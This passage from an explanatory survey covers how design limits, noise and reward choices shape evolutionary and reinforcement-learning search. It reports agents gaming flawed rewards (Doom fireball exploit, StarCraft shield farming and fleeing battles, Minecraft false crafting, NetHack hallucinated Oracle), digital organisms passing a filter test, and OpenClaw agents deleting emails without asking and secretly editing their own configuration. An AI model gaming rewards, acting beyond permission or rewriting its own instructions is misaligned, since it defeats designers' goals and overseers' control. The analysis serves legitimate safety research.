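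A more sophisticated controller could detect whether the ground is frictionless, then slide if it is and walk if it isn't. It would average 1.5 metres and beat the honest gait. This is much less of a problem, because the real robot always has friction under it, so the controller would walk if it detected that friction correctly.

It is hard to decide what to randomize and by how much. Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing, so the designer often has to adjust the simulator through many experiments. They find it especially hard to see how to add noise for walking robots, whose foot contacts are badly simulated but essential to the task. A designer can randomize the colour of the floor without making walking harder, but a gait has to use friction. Adding noise was also not enough for the neural networks in the swarm comparison.

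### An agent trained in a learned model of Doom

Jakobi's method depends on knowing which parts of the simulator are doubtful. This is harder to know when the simulator is a neural network trained on recordings, a kind of training environment that Dharna and colleagues describe as increasingly common. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built such a simulator for a task in the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

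The researchers recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A small controller with 1,088 parameters then trained entirely inside the second network's predictions.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that often stopped the monsters in the model from firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. These movements did not work in the real game. Random play had probably never produced them, so the model had no recordings from which to learn their effects. Sims's creatures had also exploited errors, but those were in hand-written physics, where a programmer could find and fix them.

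Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by adding randomness. Their model predicted a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly it chose among them. They trained the controller at five temperatures and tested it over 100 episodes of the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
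| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller almost always survived to the end in the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scored 210. With so little randomness, the model never switched to the less likely outcome in which a monster fires, so the controller had nothing to avoid and needed no special way of moving to survive. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored lower in the model but well above the previous best result of 820 in the real game. At 1.30, the model was so erratic that the controller learned less, although its real scores varied much less between episodes.

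The researchers would not have chosen 1.15 from the scores inside the model, because those scores fell steadily as the temperature rose. They had to test in the real game to find the best setting. Raising the temperature randomizes every prediction at once, so it removes the need to list doubtful features. But it also adds noise to the predictions that the model gets right, which explains why more randomness eventually hurts performance.

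Ha and Schmidhuber could also have restricted what the controller saw. It had access to the model's hidden state, a memory of what had happened so far. They compare this to letting a player read the game engine's memory. This access made exploits easier to find, but it also improved performance. In a separate car-racing task, a controller without the hidden state scored 632, or 788 with an extra layer, compared with 906 for the full version. Removing the hidden state from the Doom agent might not have prevented the exploit, because the agent stopped the fireballs through ordinary movements.

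For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber propose correcting the model repeatedly. The researchers run the trained agent in the real game, add its play to the recordings, and retrain the model and then the agent. If the agent has learned to make fireballs vanish in the model, the new recordings will include fireballs that don't vanish. As with the transferability approach, the real trials test the behaviours that the search favours. The Doom task needed only one round, so their results don't show how many corrections a more complex world would need.

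### Drones that command speeds instead of rotors

The drone experiments in Scheper and de Croon (2017), *Abstraction, Sensory-Motor Coordination, and the Reality Gap in Evolutionary Robotics*, combined noise with a restriction on actions. Three identical drones had to form a triangle with sides of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.3 metres. The researchers evolved two neural networks for the task. The low-level network adjusted the speeds of the rotors. The high-level network chose only a velocity, of up to half a metre per second along each of two axes, and a conventional flight controller converted it into rotor commands. For both networks, the simulator randomly varied the drones' physical constants by up to 5 percent.

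The networks did about equally well in simulation. The low-level one formed the triangle without a collision in 79 percent of test flights and the high-level one in 84 percent, with average errors of about 2 centimetres. On real drones, the low-level network quickly lost stability, and the drones tilted beyond the permitted 20 degrees. The researchers found it hard to identify the cause because the network had many inputs and the drones reacted so fast. The high-level network worked on the real drones, with an average error of 3.4 centimetres in one flight, even though the drones disturbed one another with air from their rotors, an effect the simulator left out.

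The flight controller was decisive because it measured the drone's actual speed and kept correcting it. Errors in the simulated rotors therefore mattered only if the drone could no longer follow its commands reasonably well. With simulated drones that responded more than four times as slowly as the real ones, the high-level network's success rate fell only from 96 to 87 percent. It dropped to zero when the slow drones also oscillated strongly.

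This kind of restriction, which Scheper and de Croon call abstraction, also made the search faster. The simulator no longer had to reproduce fast rotor movements, so it could use time steps 20 times as long, and evolution took 30 minutes instead of 18 hours. However, the high-level network cannot perform any manoeuvre that requires direct control of the rotors. It is also unclear how to choose the right level of abstraction for a new task, and a poor choice could exclude the best solution.

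The result suggests that randomizing a few constants by 5 percent was not enough for the low-level network, but it doesn't rule out that more noise would have worked. Scheper and de Croon think that a better model of the drone or a network with memory might also have closed the gap. Even with abstraction, collisions were still the main cause of failed flights in simulation, so the researchers suggest changing the score to penalize them explicitly.

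### Open-ended search in a measured simulator

Simulator errors are especially problematic when the search rewards novelty, because a behaviour that is impossible for real robots can count as a discovery. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (Mattson and colleagues) searched for new group behaviours in a swarm of eight small robots. Each robot could detect only whether another robot was in front of it. Its program consisted of four numbers: a forward speed and a turning speed for when it saw a robot, and another pair for when it didn't.

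With the default simulator, the search found two behaviours: following the walls and milling around a common centre. Neither worked in reality because collisions in that simulator had no friction, so real robots got stuck where simulated ones slid past, as in the swarm comparison.

The researchers then measured how the real robots collided and adjusted the simulated friction until the simulated collisions looked like the real ones. They also lowered the maximum forward speed from 20 to 9 centimetres per second, because faster robots did not detect each other in time. Some problems were easier to solve by changing the robots. For example, adding a bumper around each robot meant the simulator did not have to reproduce collisions between one robot's body and another's wheels.

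With the measured simulator, 27 of 30 programs worked on the real robots within three attempts, and about two thirds worked on the first. With the default simulator, 5 of 18 worked within three attempts, and 4 worked on the first. The two groups are not perfectly comparable, because half of the 30 programs came from a search that used a different measure of novelty.

The improvement is large, but the researchers corrected the evaluator and restricted the design space at the same time, so the totals do not show how much each change contributed. Friction explains why wall-following and milling disappeared from the search results. The speed limit addressed a separate fault in the robots' sensing, and was easier than modelling that fault or fitting faster sensors. The experiment did not test large random variations or a learned prediction of transferability, so it does not show how those remedies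 compare with a speed limit. The limit also excluded every behaviour that requires more than half the robots' original top speed, including any that might have worked despite the late detections.

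## Maze experiments and what limits cost the search

A limit on the design space rules out some designs, such as faster swarm robots or crawling humanoids, and it can also keep a search from finding designs it permits. An evolutionary algorithm reaches a good design through many small changes, and if the limit forbids a design along the way, the search may never get there. An imperfect objective can also prevent the search from getting there, by giving the intermediate designs such low scores that they leave no offspring. Researchers have studied this second problem with simulated robots in mazes, and in one case from the same experiments, a limit helped.

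### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to nearby walls, and four showed roughly where the goal was. The usual objective is how close the robot is to the goal when its time runs out. In the harder of the two mazes, dead ends led close to the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end could therefore outscore one that had completed the first part of the route. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive.

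They compared it with novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending up where few others have. The algorithm compares each robot's final position with those of the current population and with an archive of positions that were unusual when a robot first reached them. The score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest of those positions and dist is the squared distance. Suppose k is 3. A robot in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 5. A robot in a rarely visited corner, with neighbours 10, 11 and 12 units away, scores about 122, even if the corner is far from the goal. As more robots reach the corner, its score falls and the search moves on.

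As a control, a third method chose parents at random. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze:

| Maze | Novelty | Distance to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Harder maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze without two of its outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

Even in the easier maze, the distance objective needed about three times as many tests as novelty search. In the harder maze, it was no more useful than choosing parents at random.

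Novelty search changed only the score, not the design space. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that novelty is not an objective in the usual sense, because it does not describe where the search should go. But the algorithm still maximizes novelty, so they solved the maze by replacing the objective in the broader sense.

However, the objective that Lehman and Stanley replaced, straight-line distance to the goal, was a rather poor one. A designer who knew the maze could have measured distance along the corridors, so that every step along the route raised the score. The maze comparison did not include this objective. Lehman and Stanley would probably reply that it requires the designer to know the route already, which is their general complaint about carefully staged objectives.

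Novelty search also needs the designer's knowledge to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley tried several ways of measuring these differences in the harder maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times per run instead of once had little effect. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treating all positions within a square as the same made the search about three times slower. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in unrelated parts of the maze could count as the same.

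### Limits that made the search easier

The last row of the table shows how much novelty search depended on the outer walls. Without two of them, robots could drive off into empty space and easily end up somewhere new without learning anything about corridors. A robot outside the maze with neighbours 100, 110 and 120 units away would have a novelty score of about 12,200, a hundred times that of the robot in the rarely visited corner.

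The walls were therefore a useful design limit. They removed many behaviours without changing the score or the neural networks, much as removing the lagoon would have done in the boat race. They mattered far less to the search that used distance to the goal. That search rarely succeeded either way (3 of 40 runs with walls, 2 of 100 without), and the difference could easily be chance. How much a limit helps can therefore depend on the objective used with it.

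A designer can get a similar effect without walls. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (Lehman and Stanley, 2010) introduced minimal criteria novelty search, which gives a candidate credit for novelty only if it meets a basic requirement. If robots must finish inside the maze, the robot with 12,200 points gets no credit. The idea comes from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to survive and reproduce. In two maze experiments, the method found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or search with a conventional objective.

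The requirement has to be easy enough for some early candidates to meet. If none do, they all score zero and the algorithm chooses parents at random, a method that solved the harder maze in only 4 of 40 runs. Layzell would have had the same problem if he had required a strong output from his circuits from the start. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) examines how strict the requirement should be. In Chromaria, an artificial world by Soros and Stanley, a creature has to plant itself somewhere with colours similar to its own before it can have offspring.

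A minimal requirement can replace the score. Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and robots together in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The mazes grew more complex, and a single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful paths without an archive or a measure of novelty.

Bounds do not necessarily remove the benefits of novelty either. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) shows that novelty search favours candidates whose offspring behave in widely different ways, even when the range of possible behaviours is bounded.

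Sometimes the results of an unrestricted search show which limit would help. Dharna and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind used FunSearch, a system that evolves computer programs with a language model, on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. The researchers noticed that some high-scoring programs treated certain rearrangements of a point's coordinates as equivalent, and found that the resulting sets had the same symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets. The restricted search quickly found much larger sets, which led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on the size of the largest cap set. The restriction could have excluded even larger asymmetric sets, but it left far fewer candidates to search.

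### A forbidden design on the way to a better one

A small invented example shows how a limit can block the route to a permitted design. A robot must have the same number of legs on each side, and it has parts for at most seven legs. Each mutation adds or removes one leg. The search keeps a new robot only if it scores higher than its parent. The last two columns subtract a penalty of λ points if the sides are unequal:

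| Legs, left + right | Allowed | Score | With λ = 0.5 | With λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 + 2 | No | 11 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 3 + 3 | Yes | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 + 3 | No | 16.5 | 16 | 14.5 |

The best permitted robot has six legs. A search that starts from a four-legged robot and rejects every forbidden ("infeasible") robot never finds it, because adding a leg to either side breaks the rule.

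With a penalty of 0.5, the search gets past five legs but ends with a forbidden seven-legged robot. With a penalty of 2, six legs score best, but the search cannot get past four. No fixed penalty works, because it would have to be below 1 for the five-legged robot to beat the four-legged one and above 1.5 for six legs to beat seven. The designer could start with a small penalty and raise it later, or let the search keep some candidates that score worse than their parents.

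Zhou and He prove in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems* that penalties can reproduce two simpler rules, depending on the coefficient. Under the first, a permitted candidate always beats a forbidden one. Under the second, the candidate with the higher unpenalized score always wins. In the example, the search gets stuck at four legs under the first rule and reaches seven under the second.

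Repair changes a forbidden candidate into a permitted one before it is tested. If the repair adds a leg to the shorter side, the five-legged robot becomes the best permitted design in one step. If it removes a leg from the longer side, the search returns to four legs. A repair rule can therefore steer the search, and a designer may mistake its effect for the objective's.

Some algorithms keep a second population for forbidden candidates. They select these only for how close they come to meeting the rule, so the five-legged robot doesn't compete with permitted ones. One of its offspring may have six legs and join the main population. The forbidden candidates can contribute much, and sometimes most, of the final design's genetic material.

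The algorithm can also treat rule-breaking as a separate objective to minimize. The five-legged robot then survives alongside the four-legged one, because it scores higher but breaks the rule. Once a six-legged robot appears, it beats both. The seven-legged robot survives too, but the designer can choose the best robot that breaks no rule. This method avoids the conflict over the size of the penalty, but it would fail if the fifth leg lowered the score to 9, because the four-legged robot would then be better on both objectives. The second population would still keep the five-legged robot in that case.

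The simplest solution is to let mutations add legs only in pairs, so a robot can go from four legs to six in one mutation without passing through a forbidden design. NASA's team did something similar when it designed a single antenna arm and copied it four times. This kind of limit leaves no gaps between permitted designs, but the designer has to know in advance which changes need to happen together.

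### When forbidden candidates help

Yu and Zhou (2008), in *On the usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search*, derived a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for forbidden candidates to help. They also proved that keeping such candidates can turn a problem that is hard for an evolutionary algorithm into an easy one.

The leg example roughly illustrates the difference if a mutation can add more than one leg. Suppose each side gains a leg in 1 percent of offspring, independently of the other side. If the search rejects uneven robots, both sides must gain a leg in the same offspring, which takes 10,000 offspring on average. If it can keep an uneven robot, the first leg takes about 50 offspring and the matching one about 100, or about 150 in total.

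*Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) reinterprets an earlier theoretical analysis of two simple test problems, which had found that forbidden candidates could help or hinder, depending on the problem. The paper concludes that the important effect is on the chance of finding the best solution at all, rather than on how the running time grows. In the leg example, with a budget of 1,000 offspring, the search that rejects uneven robots succeeds about 10 percent of the time, while the other almost always succeeds. The paper also reports that treating rule-breaking as a separate objective worked better than the earlier methods, but it tested too few problems to establish a general ranking.

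Practical problems can contain similar traps. For instance, when engineers assign software components to computers, constraints can put the good solutions where a standard algorithm will almost certainly not reach them.

Keeping forbidden candidates is wasteful when they don't lead to useful designs. *The importance of being constrained* (2022) gives a formula for how common they are when every variable has a lower and an upper bound. If each of n variables breaks its bounds with probability p, a new candidate is forbidden with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, about 30 percent of candidates are forbidden for a body with 36 adjustable dimensions, such as Ha's Ant, and nearly all are forbidden for a design with 1,000. When so many candidates are forbidden, the designer's method for handling violations may influence the search as much as the algorithm does.

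In most real applications, according to the same source, nobody can evaluate a forbidden candidate at all. The second population partly avoids this difficulty, because it needs only a measure of how far each candidate breaks the rule. Some rules, such as a limit on the number of legs, can be checked from the design alone, but finding out whether a robot will damage itself often takes a test run.

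### Whether fixed objectives mislead ambitious searches

Lehman and Stanley draw a much broader conclusion from the maze results. They argue that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps that lead to them, because those steps may look nothing like the result. The flatworm ancestors of humans, for example, looked little like humans.

One example is Picbreeder, a website where users evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like and can build on each other's results. Users found pictures that resembled faces, cars and butterflies, often starting from pictures that looked like something else. When researchers later made such pictures the objective, the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again.

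But the searches with an objective had a harder task in this comparison. Picbreeder's users could succeed by finding any recognizable picture, whereas the later searches had to reproduce a particular one. Users who tried to evolve a specific kind of image also often failed. Picbreeder is good evidence that an open search can find valuable things nobody asked for, but weaker evidence that it is the best way to reach a chosen target.

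A simulated two-legged robot provides a more direct test. A score for distance can reward a robot for falling as far as possible, as Sims's did. Novelty search also rewards new ways of falling at first, but once these run out, the robot has to stay upright for longer to do something new. Over 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for the conventional objective. The best robots travelled 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. Novelty search achieved this without rewarding distance or placing any limit on the body.

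Lehman and Stanley also tested how the methods performed as mazes became harder, running each method ten times on each of 360 randomly generated mazes. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes, and its advantage held as the mazes became more complex. But its success rate also fell, and no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was longer than 80 steps.

These results support the claim that simple objectives can mislead a search. They do not establish that giving up the objective makes ambitious goals reachable, and Lehman and Stanley say novelty search does not solve every problem. The results also do not rule out that a better objective would work. Researchers have since solved deceptive problems by splitting one objective into several, without explicitly rewarding novelty.

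### Control and creativity

Joel Lehman later approached open-ended search as a safety problem. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy. The designer sets incentives and conditions but does not specify the products, and so influences each one only indirectly. They imagine one society in which scientists study and share whatever they like, and another in which a central agency controls what they study and share. The first may discover and spread dangerous weapons, while the second may make little progress.

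Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence from biology. Breeders tamed foxes in 30 generations, which suggests that people can redirect the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest harmed the ecosystem and didn't control the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether anyone can resolve the tension between control and creativity, and they offer few firm recommendations.

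The maze experiments suggest that the tension is not always present. The outer walls reduced the variety of places a robot could reach, but the lost variety did not help to solve the maze, and the walls raised novelty search's success rate from 5 to almost 98 percent. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that the rules of Go made the search for new strategies tractable for AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players.

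A limit that helps at first can stop the search later. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds hard to predict but can learn to predict better by studying earlier ones. They discuss AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month because the tasks were not rich enough and the agent's neural network was too small. They also cite four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed for open-ended evolution. One is that individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they reproduce, and another is that the encoding should not limit how complex they can become. These two conditions are compatible because restricting which individuals reproduce does not require limiting their potential complexity.

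The maze experiments had no safety requirement. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark that adds one. Novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. They report no results for it. The benchmark would be difficult because running a robot is usually the only way to learn whether it will crash. An algorithm could try to predict crashes, but it would have no examples of crashes to learn from. A very cautious algorithm would avoid unfamiliar corridors, which novelty search rewards robots for exploring.

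### Constraints that go out of date

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that constraints may stop working as an open-ended system gains new skills and its environment changes. They also argue that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, where improving any two necessarily worsens the third. Their main argument is conceptual. By definition, an open-ended system eventually produces things that an observer's current model predicts less well, so a safety check at one time may not cover what the system produces later. But less predictable results are not necessarily more harmful, and they acknowledge that the definition alone does not imply a loss of alignment with human values.

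They support the argument with incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts. In one incident, the agent had an instruction to ask before acting on an email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the memory and dropped the instruction. The agent then began deleting emails. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly task that added instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

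The rule about asking first was still suitable, but it disappeared because it was stored as text in a memory that the agent's own software could discard. The rule would have survived if the email service had required the user's confirmation before deleting anything. The second incident also involved instructions that the agent could change. Both cases support putting limits where the system can't change or remove them more than they support the claim that limits go out of date.

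Ofria's digital organisms fit that claim better, because his first filter failed once some of them evolved to stop copying themselves during the test. The satellites' new orbit made the score for NASA's antenna out of date, but the size limit still applied. A limit on something the designer directly cares about is likely to last longer than one that relies on a test the system can learn to pass.

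The trilemma is too strong if it means that every safety limit must slow the search or reduce useful novelty. The maze walls and FunSearch's symmetry rule both made discoveries easier, though neither was a safety measure. A safety limit could do the same if it happened to exclude unproductive candidates, but this isn't guaranteed.

Despite their warning, Sheth and colleagues recommend constraints, including rules the system must never break and limits on how much each new product may differ from the last. Another proposal is to keep exploration within a set distance of behaviours already known to be safe. This could work well if safe behaviours form a continuous path. If unsafe ones separate them, as the five-legged robot separates four-legged robots from six-legged ones, the search has to jump across the gap without testing anything in between. The set distance must then be at least as wide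 as the gap, but a larger distance also lets the search try more unchecked behaviours.

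## Game and simulation agents with more or less freedom of action

The maze experiments compared a maze with all its outer walls to one missing two of them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead varied agents' freedom by degrees. They trained reinforcement learning agents on deliberately flawed rewards, made some agents more capable than others, and measured how well each served the intended goal.

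### Finer actions under a flawed reward

The study used four environments: highway traffic in which the agent drove some of the cars, a COVID-19 epidemic in which it set the restrictions, a simulated diabetes patient who needed insulin, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each, a true reward represented the intended goal, but the agents trained on a proxy reward. The researchers wrote nine proxies in all. Some gave a factor the wrong weight, for instance by penalizing hard acceleration too little. Others measured something slightly different from the goal, such as average speed instead of average commuting time, or ignored part of it, such as the political cost of a lockdown.

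An agent can raise average speed, a seemingly sensible substitute for commuting time, by using its cars to block an on-ramp. Suppose 50 cars all travel at 20 metres per second. If ten of them wait on the ramp and the other 40 then travel at 30, the average rises to 24 metres per second, although the ten waiting commuters never arrive.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's neural network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. They varied precision by rounding the traffic agent's commands to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 1, for example, the agent could not choose 0.4. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Many policies probably scored about equally well on the proxy but differed widely in true performance, and finer control led training towards the worse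 ones.

In this case, limiting precision would have protected the intended goal while barely reducing the proxy reward. But the researchers had not chosen the rounding to exclude a particular exploit, so there is no reason to expect rounding to remove bad policies before good ones in another task. With a correct reward, finer control would probably help, because cars could merge more smoothly.

The study also found sudden shifts, in which a small increase in capability changed the agent's behaviour and sharply reduced the true reward. These shifts occurred when the network was made larger, but not when the agent was given finer actions. A larger network also widens the design space, because it can express more policies. A designer who tested only networks below the threshold would have had no warning, so Pan and colleagues proposed detectors that flag unusual policies.

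These were small agents from 2022, each trained for a single task, so they are weak evidence about today's language-model agents. But a later case from the dungeon game NetHack supports the same conclusion. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Its designers used a language model to judge which events looked like progress, and rewarded the agent for those events. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, which no earlier method had managed, but it never left the first level. Instead, it ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the test used only the displayed character.

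Earlier algorithms had not found this trick in the same environment. The designers suspect that their agent explored more thoroughly and so encountered rarer features of the game. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve, because a weaker algorithm may miss an intricate exploit.

### Hide-and-seek with walls and a penalty

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The hiders had a head start in which they could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. After that, they earned a point for each step in which no seeker saw any of them and lost a point for every other step. The seekers were scored the opposite way.

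In this game, the hiders at first ran away across an endless plain. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders ran backwards carrying a piece of wall to block the seekers' view, and always won. However, the technology publisher Packt, summarizing OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, describes endless running as rare. Along with the walls, the researchers added a 10-point penalty for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square.

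If the penalty applies at every step, a hider that stays outside scores −9 per step even when nobody sees it, which is worse than the −1 for being seen. But being hidden scores two points more per step than being seen, so a hider could still gain from a single step outside if it kept the team hidden for more than five extra steps, whereas a solid wall would keep the hider inside.

The hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that the simulator let it pass through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The penalty depended on the agents' positions, not the ramps', so it did not cover this trick. In a simpler version of the game, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside. Baker and colleagues do not say whether they added this rule because of the ramps, but it would have removed the incentive to push them out, while leaving the wall unrepaired.

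The seekers found another gap in the physics. Agents could push themselves along even when their feet were off the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, hold on to it and "surf" to the hiders' shelter. Allowing that push only on the ground would have prevented surfing. Baker and colleagues left the physics unchanged and counted surfing as the fifth of six stages of strategy, because the hiders then learned to lock every box before building a shelter. Whether surfing was an exploit depends on whether the researchers wanted realistic physics or a longer contest.

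Surfing appeared only after about 380 million games. The researchers had thought the contest was over at the fourth stage, after roughly 110 million games, when the hiders learned to lock the ramps far from their shelter. A designer who declared the simulator safe then would have run less than a third of the games it took for surfing to appear.

The agents also went through more stages when there were walls. With full variation in the other settings, they went through six stages with walls and four without. With one agent per team, they went through six with walls and two without, and the hiders without walls went back to running away behind a box. This resembles the effect of the outer walls on novelty search. However, Baker and colleagues removed the inner and outer walls together, so the comparison does not show how much the outer walls alone contributed.

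A boundary penalty had a clearer drawback in a related game, in which the hiders had to protect food. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner before the chase began and trapped them there with boxes. Much the same strategy emerged with or without a penalty for going near the wall, but it took 35 billion samples of experience without the penalty, 70 billion when the penalty started with the chase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout.

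### StarCraft agents that farmed shields and left the battlefield

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. Because wins are rare at first, the usual reward gives 1 for each point of damage, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for a victory, scaled so that the maximum total is around 20.

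Some enemies have shields that recharge when nobody attacks them for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to spare these enemies, let their shields recharge, and then shoot the shields down again. Suppose there are five enemies, each with 100 points of health and a 50-point shield. The intended maximum reward, before scaling, is 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning. If all five shields recharge once, the agents can earn another 250 points, as much as the kill and win bonuses combined. They can still collect those bonuses if they win before time runs out.

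Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers patched this exploit but don't say how. One possible repair is to subtract a point for each point an enemy recovers. Recharging a shield would then subtract 50 points and destroying it would add 50, so the cycle would earn nothing, just as a loop earns nothing under the potential-based bonuses discussed for the boat race. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lighter version of the benchmark, notes that total reward can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate, so the incentive may have survived in some form.

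Reward repair is harder for the agents that ran out of their area of control and let the built-in AI fight for them. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls that they appeared in the first experiments without reward shaping, so the reward was probably the benchmark's simpler option of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. That reward offers no shields to farm and matches the goal of winning battles, but agents can earn it without doing the fighting themselves. The rising score looked like progress until the researchers watched the agents play. Dharna and colleagues place this episode after the shield patch, which fits poorly with Foerster's account, so it is unclear which exploit came first.

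Besides changing the boundary logic, Samvelyan and colleagues limited what the game does automatically for the agents in two ways. In the ordinary game, an idle unit strikes back when attacked, but they disabled this for the agents' units. They also let an agent attack only enemies within a shooting range of 6, although it can see to a distance of 9. Otherwise, it could order an attack on a distant enemy and the game would move it into range.

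Scripted play would have been a tempting shortcut in some battles but useless in others. A hand-written controller tested for comparison won 90 percent of the time in one of the 14 scenarios, where the best learning algorithm won 99 percent, and it never won in nine others. If the built-in AI was about as good as the hand-written controller, running away could easily have worked better than an untrained team's own play while keeping the team from becoming much better.

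### A false crafting reward in Minecraft

Designers can also influence an agent through the policy it starts from. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes agents that learned to play Minecraft with a simulated keyboard and mouse. They first learned to imitate about 70,000 hours of online videos. They were then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each new item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make.

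Dharna and colleagues report a loophole in the reward. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears there although the player has not made it. The player can't use it, but the reward function counted it. An agent that started from the general model learned to collect rewards for items it did not have, such as the crafting table it needed for better tools. This did not happen with an agent that started from an "early-game" model, which had extra training on videos of the first minutes of play.

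The early-game model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the general one before reinforcement learning, so it had a better chance of discovering what a table makes possible. After reinforcement learning, it made iron pickaxes in over 80 percent of games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Its total reward was 25, compared with about 13 for the agent that started from the general model. The objective also penalized the agent for moving away from its starting policy. Without this penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 games, probably because the agent forgot skills before it needed them.

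The narrower start changed which behaviours the search was likely to try first. It did not change the reward or shrink the design space, since the agent could still have clicked on the recipe book. This protects against the trick only while real crafting earns more reward. The reward could have been repaired directly by counting crafting events for items that players have to craft, because the game does not record the trick as a crafting event.

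It is uncertain how much the loophole mattered. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers believed it was the main reason the agent that started from the general model could not make even a basic pickaxe. But *Video PreTraining (VPT)* reports that this agent learned everything up to mining iron ore, which requires a pickaxe, and suggests that the agent then failed because it was too unlikely to try smelting the ore. The two accounts may describe different runs.

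### Masks, shields and constraints

Action masking is the simplest of several general techniques for limiting what a reinforcement learning agent does. A policy usually assigns each action a number and converts the numbers into probabilities. If three actions have the numbers 2, 1 and 0, the standard conversion gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. A mask replaces the number of a forbidden action with minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If the first action is forbidden, the other two get 73 and 27 percent. The StarCraft benchmark needs a mask because the program stops with an error if an agent chooses an unavailable action, such as attacking an enemy out of range.

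A mask that checks only whether an action is available now can miss the action's later effects. The StarCraft agents, for example, left the battlefield through a series of ordinary moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with a shield, a program that works out in advance which actions could make a later violation unavoidable. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or let the agent choose and replace the choice only if it is unsafe.

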